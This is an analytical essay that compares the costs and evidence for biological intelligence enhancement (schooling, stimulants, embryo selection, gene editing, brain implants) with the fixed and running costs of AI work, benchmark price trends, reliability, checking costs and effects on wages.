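Gilbert and Newbery's argument gives another reason for caution. With the invented figures above, the incumbent would pay up to $70 million for a product that adds only $40 million to its current profits, because it would lose half of those profits if an entrant launched the product instead. A search or software company might spend on AI for the same reason, and its spending could be rational even if it exceeds any resulting increase in profit. Brain enhancement doesn't immediately threaten large technology companies in this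 way, so its current funding may reflect both doubts about its returns and the lack of companies that need to defend themselves against it.

The AI boom also didn't begin with firms improving their most profitable products. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and spent years on expensive research before it had much to sell. Google had published the transformer and built its own chatbots, but it hesitated to release one, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which a chatbot might have replaced. False answers from a chatbot could also have damaged Google's reputation, so the replacement effect may explain only part of its hesitation.

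Google moved quickly once the threat was obvious, announcing its own chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft, which had much less search revenue to lose, had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

An investor looking in 2015 for the best existing product to improve would probably have chosen Google's search engine over a non-profit laboratory with nothing to sell. Someone could make a bet on brain enhancement today that is as risky as a bet on that laboratory was then, and might prove right. But they would be betting on a radical product from a new entrant, so they could hardly justify it by arguing that firms earn most by improving what they already sell.

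## What biological gains in cognition cost

School already raises scores on intelligence tests, so anyone selling a way to make people cleverer has to compete with it. Its price and results are a baseline for drugs, genetic interventions and implants, although school isn't a biological augmentation.

### Schooling

Children who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing graduates with early leavers would exaggerate how much school raises scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates, covering more than 600,000 participants, from studies that used three kinds of comparison to try to avoid this problem.

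| Who the researchers compared | IQ points gained from one more year |
|---|---|
| People with similar early test scores who then got different amounts of education | 1.2 |
| People before and after a law made children stay in school longer | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

One of the new laws raised compulsory schooling in Norway from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. Men took an intelligence test when they entered military service at 19, and each extra year of school added an average of 3.7 points to their scores, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*.

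The 5.2-point gain is the least useful to an employer, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that followed those children into adulthood. Part of the gain also comes from tests of reading, arithmetic and other skills that schools teach directly. The gains from changes in the law seem to last, with no sign of decline in people as old as 71.

The estimated gain of 1.2 points may be too high. Early tests are imprecise, so two teenagers with the same score can differ in ability, and the abler one is more likely to go to university. Part of the estimated gain may therefore be a difference that existed before university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that the benefit of higher education is smaller after correcting for this imprecision. Nobody has established whether the gains from each year can be added together.

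American public schools spend roughly $17,000 a year on each pupil. If a year of school adds 2.1 IQ points, each point costs about $8,000. The other two estimates give costs of about $14,000 and $3,300 per point. These calculations treat all school spending as the cost of raising IQ, although schools also teach pupils to read and look after them while their parents work.

### Stimulant drugs

Modafinil treats narcolepsy, and methylphenidate, often sold as Ritalin, treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some healthy people take these drugs to concentrate. In a typical trial, researchers give healthy volunteers one of the drugs or a placebo and test them a few hours later.

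Roberts and colleagues pooled such trials in 2020 and found that, on average, modafinil improved performance by about 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by about 0.21. On the IQ scale, those gains would be about 2 and 3 points, enough to move an average person to the 55th or 58th percentile. But most of the trials measured narrower skills, such as recalling words or paying attention to a dull task, so we can't assume that IQ would rise by the same amount.

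Stimulants may impair performance on harder problems. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers puzzles in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On stimulants the volunteers spent longer and tried more combinations, but they chose their moves less well. People who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

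A generic modafinil tablet can cost around a dollar. Someone who took one every working day for 40 years would spend about $10,000 for a gain of about 2 points, or roughly $5,000 a point. That is cheaper than most estimates for school, and the drug works within hours. But the estimate assumes that the drug works as well after decades as on the first day, and most trials test only one dose or a few. It also leaves out side effects such as insomnia.

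### How embryo selection works

In ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a doctor collects eggs from the mother, a laboratory fertilises them, and the parents and clinic choose an embryo to transfer to the womb. Embryo selection adds a genetic test. The laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with a trait.

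Researchers get the weights for a score by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They measure the score's accuracy by R², the share of the variation in a trait that it predicts. R² ranges from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

If parents choose the highest-scoring of n embryos, the average gain over choosing at random is about

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

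where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and i(n) is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The R² is divided by two because embryos from the same parents have only about half the genetic variation found among unrelated people.

With ten embryos, i is 1.54. If R² is 0.05, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 IQ points. The table gives the gain for other numbers of embryos and other scores.

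| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.14 | R² = 0.33 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 12.9 | 19.8 | 24.3 |

Much of the disagreement about embryo selection is over which column to use. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made the most generous assumption, that a score could capture all the inherited variation in intelligence. If half of the variation is inherited, that assumption corresponds to the last column. Even so, they expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years, with larger effects possible over several generations.

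*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis from 2016–17, estimated that common genetic variants explain at least 33% of the variation in test scores, and that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain at most 9 points. A more recent critique, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, uses a study of siblings to lower these figures to 14% and 6 points. It points out that a person's score typically changes by 8 points between two tests taken a month apart.

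### What a real family could expect

The first thorough test of embryo selection for IQ used existing genetic scores. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) paired 919 young Greek men as imaginary parents and simulated embryos from their DNA. The score they used predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points on average, and choosing the best of five, a typical number from one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5.

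Karavani and colleagues also looked at 28 large families with grown children. They used height, which genetic scores predict far better than they predict IQ, and asked what would have happened if the parents had chosen the child with the highest score. That child was the tallest in only 7 families, and in 5 was shorter than the siblings' average.

The result for any one child is therefore very uncertain. In one optimistic example, Karavani and colleagues assume that the score and the parents' IQs together capture every inherited influence on IQ. Parents of average IQ who chose from ten embryos could then expect a child with an IQ of 106, but the 95% range would run from 88 to 125, and about one child in four would still be below average.

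A score can also be less accurate within a family than R² suggests, for a reason separate from the division by two in the formula. Suppose parents with certain variants tend to earn more and buy more books. Their children may do well partly because of the money and the books, but the score will include that benefit in the variants' estimated effects. This helps predict which of two strangers will do better, but not which of two siblings will, since siblings grow up in the same home.

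About half of a polygenic score's predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families, according to a summary of *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*. If that halved the useful R² from 0.05 to 0.025, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would fall from 3.7 points to 2.6.

Parents may also have few embryos to choose from. About 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and about 60% when she is 40, so a 40-year-old with ten embryos might have four worth transferring. The best embryo also may not lead to a birth. With five embryos and an R² of 0.05, the average gain among babies born falls from 2.8 points to about 1.6 if each transfer has a 50% chance of success and parents try the next best embryo after each failure.

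Parents who also select for other traits must give up some of the gain in IQ. Karavani and colleagues show that selecting for several unrelated traits with equal weight divides the gain in each by the square root of the number of traits. Parents who cared equally about IQ and three other traits would gain 1.8 IQ points instead of 3.7.

### What the companies claim and charge

Several American companies now sell polygenic screening. Orchid calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, according to the public radio station WAER (2026). The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* reports that Nucleus Genomics screens for up to 2,000 traits, including IQ, and has put up posters in New York urging people to "Have your best baby".

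Scores have improved since Karavani and colleagues ran their simulations. The best now explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes, according to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*. The developers of one commercial score report that it explains about 16% of the variation on a short reasoning test, and its effect is only about an eighth smaller when they compare siblings. By the formula, their sibling results imply a gain of 4.4 points from five embryos and 5.8 from ten.

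They then raise the estimated gains to about 5.5 and 7.3 points, because the reasoning test is too short to measure intelligence accurately and so makes the score look less predictive than it is. The correction is reasonable in principle, since a noisy test does hide part of a real relationship. But the developers have kept secret how they calculate their score, so outsiders can't check how well it predicts. The effect was also only about two thirds as large among African American children as among those of European descent.

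Their uncorrected result is close to the critic's limit of 6 points for ten embryos, so the two sides may disagree more about whether the gain is worth having than about its size. MDLinx's *Increase a baby’s IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?* reports that another company, Heliospect Genomics, which charged $50,000 to test 100 embryos, also claimed a gain of six points.

Prices for screening embryos for IQ and other traits vary a lot. Small (2026), in *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies' Eye Color and IQ*, puts the top of the range at $50,000. A comment in *The practical guide to superbabies* says Herasight's standard product costs this much, and a health-only version without IQ costs about $20,000. Nucleus charged $5,999 for up to 20 embryos, according to *Nucleus Genomics Unveils IVF Embryo Ranking by IQ, Health and Traits* on the news aggregator Particle.news. IVF itself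 costs tens of thousands of dollars a cycle (Live Science, 2026).

The next table shows the cost per IQ point gained from one cycle with five embryos, assuming a cycle costs $25,000. The lower gain comes from Karavani and colleagues, and the higher from the commercial developers' corrected estimate.

| Who is buying | Total cost | Predicted gain | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents already having IVF, cheaper test | $5,999 | 2.5 | $2,400 |
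| Parents already having IVF, dearer test | $50,000 | 5.5 | $9,100 |
| Parents having IVF only to select, cheaper test | $31,000 | 2.5 | $12,400 |
| Parents having IVF only to select, dearer test | $75,000 | 5.5 | $13,600 |

If half of all transfers fail, as in the earlier example, each of these costs rises by about three quarters. The cheaper test still looks competitive with school for parents who need IVF anyway. The tests also provide information about other traits and diseases, so attributing their full price to IQ overstates the cost of the IQ gain, just as attributing a school's full budget to IQ would.

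But parents are paying for a forecast that can't yet be checked against adult outcomes, because the first child known to have been born after polygenic screening arrived in 2020. Testing the children early wouldn't help much. *Charting the Cognitive Development of Children Using Adult "Polygenic g Scores"* reports that, in its sample, a score's correlation with IQ was 0.03 at age 2 and 0.37 at age 25. A company that sells a bad score this year might not find out until the 2040s, and by then it may have sold the same score to thousands of other families.

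Professional societies have warned that the technique is not ready for clinical use, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. One medical concern is that the same variants can affect several traits. Karavani and colleagues cite genetic correlations between higher IQ and both autism and anorexia, so selecting for IQ could raise the risk of both conditions. The commercial developers found no increase in autistic symptoms with their score, but they studied ordinary children, not children born after embryo selection.

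### More embryos or better scores

Embryo selection gives some idea of how steeply the cost of a better brain rises with the size of the gain, a question that Yudkowsky's comparison with the enlarged bird left open. If parents could have unlimited IVF cycles at $25,000 for five embryos, and the score's R² stayed at 0.05, selecting from ten embryos would cost $50,000 and gain 3.7 points. Selecting from a thousand would take 200 cycles, more than any mother could go through. It would cost $5 million and gain 7.7 points, so each of the last four points would cost about $1.2 million.

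Improving the score is a more promising way to increase the gain, because every customer can use the same score. Karavani and colleagues estimated that with data from ten million people, the gain from choosing among ten embryos could double to about 7 points. If testing each person's DNA and intelligence cost $100, the data would cost $1 billion. Spread over a million births, that is $1,000 a child, or less than $300 for each extra point.

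Most of the expense of embryo selection, like that of software, comes before the first sale. Unlike software, however, each customer needs an IVF cycle, and the child takes about twenty years to grow up. Improvements to the polygenic score also eventually reach a limit, because the score can only predict inherited variation.

### Editing and repeated selection

Selection is limited to the embryos that two parents produce. Editing would change the embryo's DNA, and repeated selection would breed several generations in a laboratory before anyone was born.

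In repeated selection, scientists would choose the best embryos, turn some of their cells into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and start again. If each round added 3.7 points, five rounds would add about 18. The real total would probably be lower, because selection uses up some of the variation it depends on.

TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* makes a much larger projection, of about 50 IQ points. The calculation has three steps:

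1. Assume that a genetic score predicts at least a ninth of the variation in IQ. Its correlation with IQ is then at least √(1/9), or 1/3.
2. Use editing or selection to build a genome whose score is 10 standard deviations above average.
3. Multiply 10 by 1/3 to get a gain of 3.3 standard deviations in IQ, which is 50 points.

The arithmetic is right, but nobody has ever had a score that high. The weights were estimated from ordinary people, and the effects might not keep adding up in a genome so far outside the normal range. The correlation also comes from comparing unrelated people. If half of its predictive power reflects family background rather than a person's own genes, the gain would be about 35 points.

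IQ ranks people against a population, and a score of 300, which some enthusiasts speak of, would be more than 13 standard deviations above average. No test could therefore establish what such a score meant.

The essay estimates very roughly that one of these methods could produce a suitable genome for $100,000 in a few months, although no laboratory can do this now. At that price, the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026 would pay for the genomes of about 7 million children, twice as many as are born in the United States in a year.

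TsviBT thinks the biggest obstacle is that a cell needs the right epigenetic marks, as well as the right DNA, to become a healthy baby. These marks are chemical tags that help determine which genes are active, and scientists don't fully understand which marks are right or how to put them on. Researchers have produced mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but they haven't done the same in humans. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs using the nuclei of skin cells. About 9% of the eggs they fertilised developed for six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

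Editing is also difficult because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each edit added 0.1 IQ points and worked 99% of the time, a gain of 50 points would take 500 edits, and all 500 would succeed in fewer than one embryo in a hundred. Scientists would also have to know which variants cause the effect. Selection can rely on variants that are only near the causal ones, because an embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA, but editing those nearby variants would do nothing.

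In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, in which he had tried to alter one gene to make the children resistant to HIV. A court sent him to prison. When researchers at Columbia University cut a single gene in human embryos in 2020, some lost much or all of the chromosome that carried it. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which would presumably benefit from better techniques, says that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

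Animal breeding shows that selection can change traits greatly but can also cause harm. Karavani and colleagues note that selecting dairy cattle and broiler chickens for production and growth caused serious health problems. Breeders could discover such problems by raising the animals, but discovering them in people would mean waiting for children to grow up, and any children who were harmed would have had no say in the experiment.

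Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for embryos to grow up. TsviBT optimistically estimates a maximum gain of 30 to 45 IQ points, less than for embryos, because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood and many brain cells would never receive the edits. Nobody has shown that editing adults' genes raises their intelligence.

If the embryo techniques take 15 to 30 years to develop, and the children take at least 20 to grow up, the first of them would start work 35 to 50 years from now. To an investor who requires a 10% annual return, $100 of profit at that date would be worth about $1 to $4 today.

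### Brain-computer interfaces

Today's implants mostly help people who can't move or speak. Neuralink's device has about 1,000 electrodes, which a robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement. When a patient imagines moving a hand, software decodes the signals and moves a cursor. By early 2026 about 20 people had the Neuralink device. Synchron's device has 16 electrodes and goes in through a blood vessel, so the patient avoids open brain surgery.

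Engineers measure the speed of brain-computer interfaces in bits per second. A choice between two equally likely options conveys one bit, and a choice among 256 conveys eight. Neuralink's first patient reached 8 bits per second in 2024, while the company's own engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. That speed is very valuable to a man paralysed from the neck down, but it gives someone with working hands no reason to have brain surgery.

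In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned attempted speech into text. The implant was about 97% accurate with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and produced about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 in normal speech.

These devices give patients back a way to express their thoughts, but no published trial seems to show that any implant makes a healthy person reason better. The closest result is an improvement in memory, which Hampson and colleagues reported in 2018 from a human version of the rat experiment that interested Bostrom. They studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons, recording the patterns of brain activity when a patient remembered something successfully and then stimulating the brain with those patterns. Scores on picture-memory tests improved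 by about 35%. The trial was small, though, and epilepsy often damages memory, so a healthy person might gain less.

Some evidence also supports Bostrom's doubt that a faster connection would help healthy people much. Zheng and Meister at Caltech estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion.

TsviBT has more hope for links between parts of one brain, or between two people's brains, because neurons can already work with other neurons. But a large effect within one brain would probably need more than a million connections, and current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. Going from thousands of electrodes to millions would therefore require less damaging electrodes and a way to power the device and remove heat.

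Nobody sells an implant that improves reasoning, so there is no market price. A rough guide is the $50,000 in revenue per operation that Neuralink assumed in its plans for investors, which Bloomberg reported in 2025. That could be very good value for a paralysed patient, but a healthy buyer would get no known improvement in reasoning.

### Neurons as computers

Some companies want to use living neurons outside the human body. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its collaborators reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish, a system called DishBrain, got better at the video game Pong when electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. In 2025 the company began selling a computer with human neurons for about $35,000, and said the cells could live for up to six months. Neurons use very little energy, which was George Church's main economic argument for biology. But a laptop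 lasts for years, and no one has shown that a dish of neurons can do any commercial task more cheaply than a chip. For now, the most likely customers are laboratories, which can use the cells to study drugs and diseases.

### The methods side by side

The costs in the table are not strictly comparable, because the effects of school and embryo selection are meant to last a lifetime, while a stimulant wears off by the next day.

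| Method | Gain in healthy people | Cost | Delay before use | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of school | 1 to 5 IQ points | about $17,000, or $3,300 to $14,000 a point | a year | good for children, weaker for university and for many years added together |
| Modafinil or methylphenidate | equivalent to 2 to 3 points on narrow tests | around $1 a dose for generic modafinil | hours | many small trials, mostly of short-term use |
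| Embryo selection | none measured yet; 2.5 to 5.5 points predicted from five embryos | $2,400 to $13,600 a point, more if transfers fail | about 20 years | simulations and studies of siblings, but no selected children followed to adulthood |
| Embryo editing or repeated selection | none; 50 points projected | perhaps $100,000 a child, if it worked | 35 to 50 years | extrapolation, with key steps not shown in humans |
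| Gene editing in adults | none; 30 to 45 points as an optimistic ceiling | unknown | unknown | speculation |
| Brain-computer interface | none in reasoning | perhaps $50,000 an operation | unknown | small trials in patients, including one of memory |

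## What machine cognition costs

An AI company spends heavily before it serves its first customer, paying researchers, collecting data and training the model on thousands of chips. This fixed cost is the same whether one person or a hundred million people use the model, whereas teaching more pupils takes more desks and teachers, and creating more embryos takes more IVF. Once the model is trained, the company pays a marginal cost for each task, mainly for time on its chips.

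If the fixed cost is F, the marginal cost is c, and customers buy n hours of work, then

average cost per hour = F/n + c

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 to run for each amount of work that would take a person an hour, and that the person charges $60 for that hour.

| Task-hours sold | Development cost per hour | Running cost per hour | Total per hour |
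|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $2 | $102 |
| 17.2 million | $58 | $2 | $60 |
| 100 million | $10 | $2 | $12 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $2 | $3 |

The machine costs the same as human labour at about 17 million hours of work, roughly what 8,600 people do in a year. It is more expensive than people for smaller amounts of work, but people can't compete with it on price for much larger amounts.

Developers also have to pay the fixed cost repeatedly, because a model may be out of date within a year. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. If both trends hold, the chip bill for training a leading model would multiply by about 3.4 each year (5 ÷ 1.49). A development cost of $3.4 billion would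 raise the break-even point in the example to 59 million hours.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The 2026 figure presumably includes the cost of serving customers as well as training, so we can't treat it all as a fixed cost.

The marginal cost isn't always small either. Many recent models reason at length before they answer. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for this reasoning every time. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agreed that it often seems more efficient to let a model reason for longer than to give it more reinforcement learning. Extra training can make new tasks possible, but largely because the model learns to use longer outputs well. If longer reasoning raised the running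 cost in the example from $2 to $20, the break-even point would rise only to 25 million hours, but an hour of work would always cost at least $20.

### Why an improved brain is harder to copy

A trained model is a file of numbers. Its owner can copy the file to another set of chips, and the copy can do everything the original can. If engineers correct a weakness, the owner can replace every copy with the corrected version.

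A pill, like AI software, is cheap to copy, but each pill adds only a little to the work of someone who still expects a salary. If a pill made engineers 2% more productive, the drug company would have to persuade 10 million engineers to take it to get the work of 200,000 extra engineers. The owner of a machine as good as an engineer could copy it 200,000 times almost for free, but would have to pay for enough chips to run the copies.

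### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 40% to 900-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI tracked the price per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) of models that could match an earlier milestone, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) and *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) examined the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the average listed price per token, adjusted for the models' capability.

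| Study | What it priced | Period | Price divided each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | a token from a model that reaches a fixed score | about three years | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman and Bye | the cheapest way to reach a fixed score | about three years | 13 |
| Zhu | the average token at a fixed level of capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

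The price of an answer can rise even as the price of a token falls. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 to answer a question, so the answer costs 10 cents. If a new model costs $2 per million but uses 100,000 tokens to reason through the same question, the answer costs 20 cents. This effect is one reason Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress than Epoch AI's earlier work did.

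The price of achieving a fixed score has fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye estimate that in January 2025 one of OpenAI's o3 models cost 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for about four hundredths of a cent a question. The decline usually slows with time. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given level, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

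Zhu found a much slower fall, using a method that fits this equation to thousands of listed prices:

log price = constant + b × capability + month effect

Capability is measured on a scale built from benchmark scores, and the month effects show how the price of a given capability changes. The adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% range from 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, because companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell and instead release a better one at a similar price. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index occurred in February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

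Averaging over all the models on sale doesn't explain why Zhu's index fell so slowly. Among models more capable than the median model of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by only about 37% a year. When the threshold was the top quarter of models at that date, it fell by about 57% a year. The other studies cover different periods and levels of performance, which may explain some of the difference between their results and Zhu's.

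The estimated decline also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's scale behaved differently for newer models, perhaps because the questions had leaked into the training data. Excluding those six reduces the estimated decline to about 29% a year, with an error range that includes zero.

An employer would most like to know the price of a completed task. Zhu published an estimate in August 2026 and withdrew it in November. In one version of the revised estimate the price falls 38% a year, and in another it more than doubles, with margins of error that include no change. The problem is that Zhu had data on each model's token use per task only for July or August 2026, and had to assume it had been the same in earlier months. We therefore have good evidence that reaching a fixed benchmark score is getting much cheaper, but not that completing the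 average task is.

### Why the best models can cost more

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running the best available models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen while the price of a given level of ability falls. Suppose this year's best model answers 60% of hard questions at $1 each. Next year, a model might match that score at 15 cents a question, 85% less, while a new model answers 80% at $5 a question, five times the price of this year's best.

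Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. As an extreme example, they report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get a high score from o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

A company that wants ordinary work done can wait for last year's best model to become cheap, but a company trying to build AGI needs abilities that no cheap model has yet.

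Falling prices may also overstate how much cheaper AI has become to provide. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be subsidising their customers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, instead estimates the underlying cost of computation. It estimates that each year, better chips provide about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these make a fixed workload about 4.5 times cheaper each year, which the report rounds down to at least 4. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. The trend may not last ten years, however, and the report warns that more advanced AI might need much more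 computation.

### What the money buys

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task they can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

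Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon h at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't measure how far the best models have advanced since.

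Most jobs require a worker to succeed much more than half the time. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those figures imply that k is about 0.58, and extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. That last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a few faulty tasks would be enough to distort it, but it shows how much shorter the horizon for dependable work can be than the 50% horizon.

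The 80% horizon has been growing too. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put its doubling time at 4.2 months. If that continued, the horizon would grow from 27 minutes to an eight-hour day in about a year and a half.

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI is one employer with demanding work, and a model can be useful without being good enough to hire. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, so a high benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee acceptable work.

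Machines compare much more favourably with people on cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what human labour would cost. This share had not increased as models improved. The cost per task had risen sharply, but only because the models were doing longer tasks.

### Failed attempts and human checking

Computers score most of METR's tasks, so the 3% figure leaves out the wages of anyone who checks the work. It also leaves out what an employer would spend dealing with failures.

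Suppose a person would take ten hours over a task and charge $600. An AI attempt costs 3% of that, or $18. Someone then checks the result, and if it is wrong, a person does the task from scratch. The expected cost is

A + C + (1 − p) × H

where A is the cost of the AI attempt, C is the cost of checking, p is the chance of success, and H is the cost of the person doing the task.

| Time spent checking | Expected cost if AI succeeds 50% of the time | Expected cost if AI succeeds 80% of the time |
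|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $378 | $198 |
| 3 hours | $498 | $318 |
| 5 hours | $618 | $438 |

If the AI is 50% reliable and its work takes one hour to check, it saves the employer $222, much less than the $582 implied by the 3% figure. If checking takes five hours, having the person do the task is cheaper. Making the AI free would reduce the employer's cost by only $18 in either case, while raising its reliability from 50% to 80% would reduce it by $180.

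Repeated attempts can help. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and a person takes an hour to check it, the employer will need two attempts on average and spend $156. If a program can do the checking, as with software tests, two attempts cost $36. But a model that misinterprets a task may make the same mistake on every attempt, and the employer then pays for several failures before giving the task to a person.

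Using another AI model as the checker has the same weakness. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two models may share blind spots, which would give the employer false confidence. They also expect human checking to become scarcer, because companies that automate junior jobs train fewer people who could later gain the experience to check difficult work. Their argument is theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured whether, or how quickly, the supply of checkers is shrinking.

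Brain enhancement could have a market because checking AI work is expensive. A pill that let someone check work 20% faster would save $30 on a three-hour check, more than the AI attempt itself costs.

### The brain's 20 watts

George Church was right that brains use little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can draw 700 watts, and perhaps twice that including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

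But one chip can serve many people at once, so comparing energy per task is fairer. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If the answer saves someone a minute of thought, the machine has used less energy than the brain would have.

The brain probably uses less energy than a machine on long tasks. No published measurement seems to settle this, but we can make a rough estimate from the $18 attempt. If a tenth of the $18 paid for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the attempt used 18 kilowatt-hours. A brain would use 0.2 kilowatt-hours in ten hours, about a ninetieth as much. At a 50% success rate, the machine would use about 180 times as much energy as the brain for each completed task.

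That would be a huge advantage for biology, but it would be worth very little money. The electricity for two attempts would cost $3.60, while the person's ten hours would cost $600, because an employer pays for the worker's time. If a worker spends $15 a day on food and the brain uses a fifth of the energy, the brain costs $3 a day to feed, or 0.6% of a $480 daily wage. A treatment that halved the brain's energy use would not make anyone noticeably cheaper to employ.

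### How computing costs could limit wages

People could respond to cheap machines by accepting lower wages. The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out how far wages might have to adjust in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), a theoretical paper about an economy with AGI.

Restrepo assumes that machines with enough computing power can do all economically valuable work, and that computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy can't keep growing without, from supplementary work, which it can. Producing energy might be bottleneck work, for example, and performing plays might be supplementary. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the rest. Wages then approach

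computing power needed to reproduce an hour of work × price of that computing power

If a chip takes two hours to do an hour of an engineer's work, and rents for $3 an hour, the engineer's wage will approach $6 an hour, because an employer could rent the chip instead of paying more.

The relevant price is what the computing power could earn in its best alternative use, which may be far more than it costs to make. If chips became so productive that they rented for $50 an hour, the engineer could earn $100. Restrepo's result therefore implies that wages become a shrinking share of total income, because computing power can keep growing much faster than the number of workers, but people wouldn't necessarily be poor.

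The same limit would apply to the pill for engineers, which loses value as engineering gets cheaper. If engineering cost $6 an hour, the pill would be worth only $240 over a 2,000-hour year.

All this depends on machines being able to do everything. Some customers may insist on a human nurse or musician, and the law may require a human judge. Restrepo also describes long-run wages, not how long wages take to reach that level. If the first machines able to do a job are very expensive to run, people could keep earning more than $6 for years.

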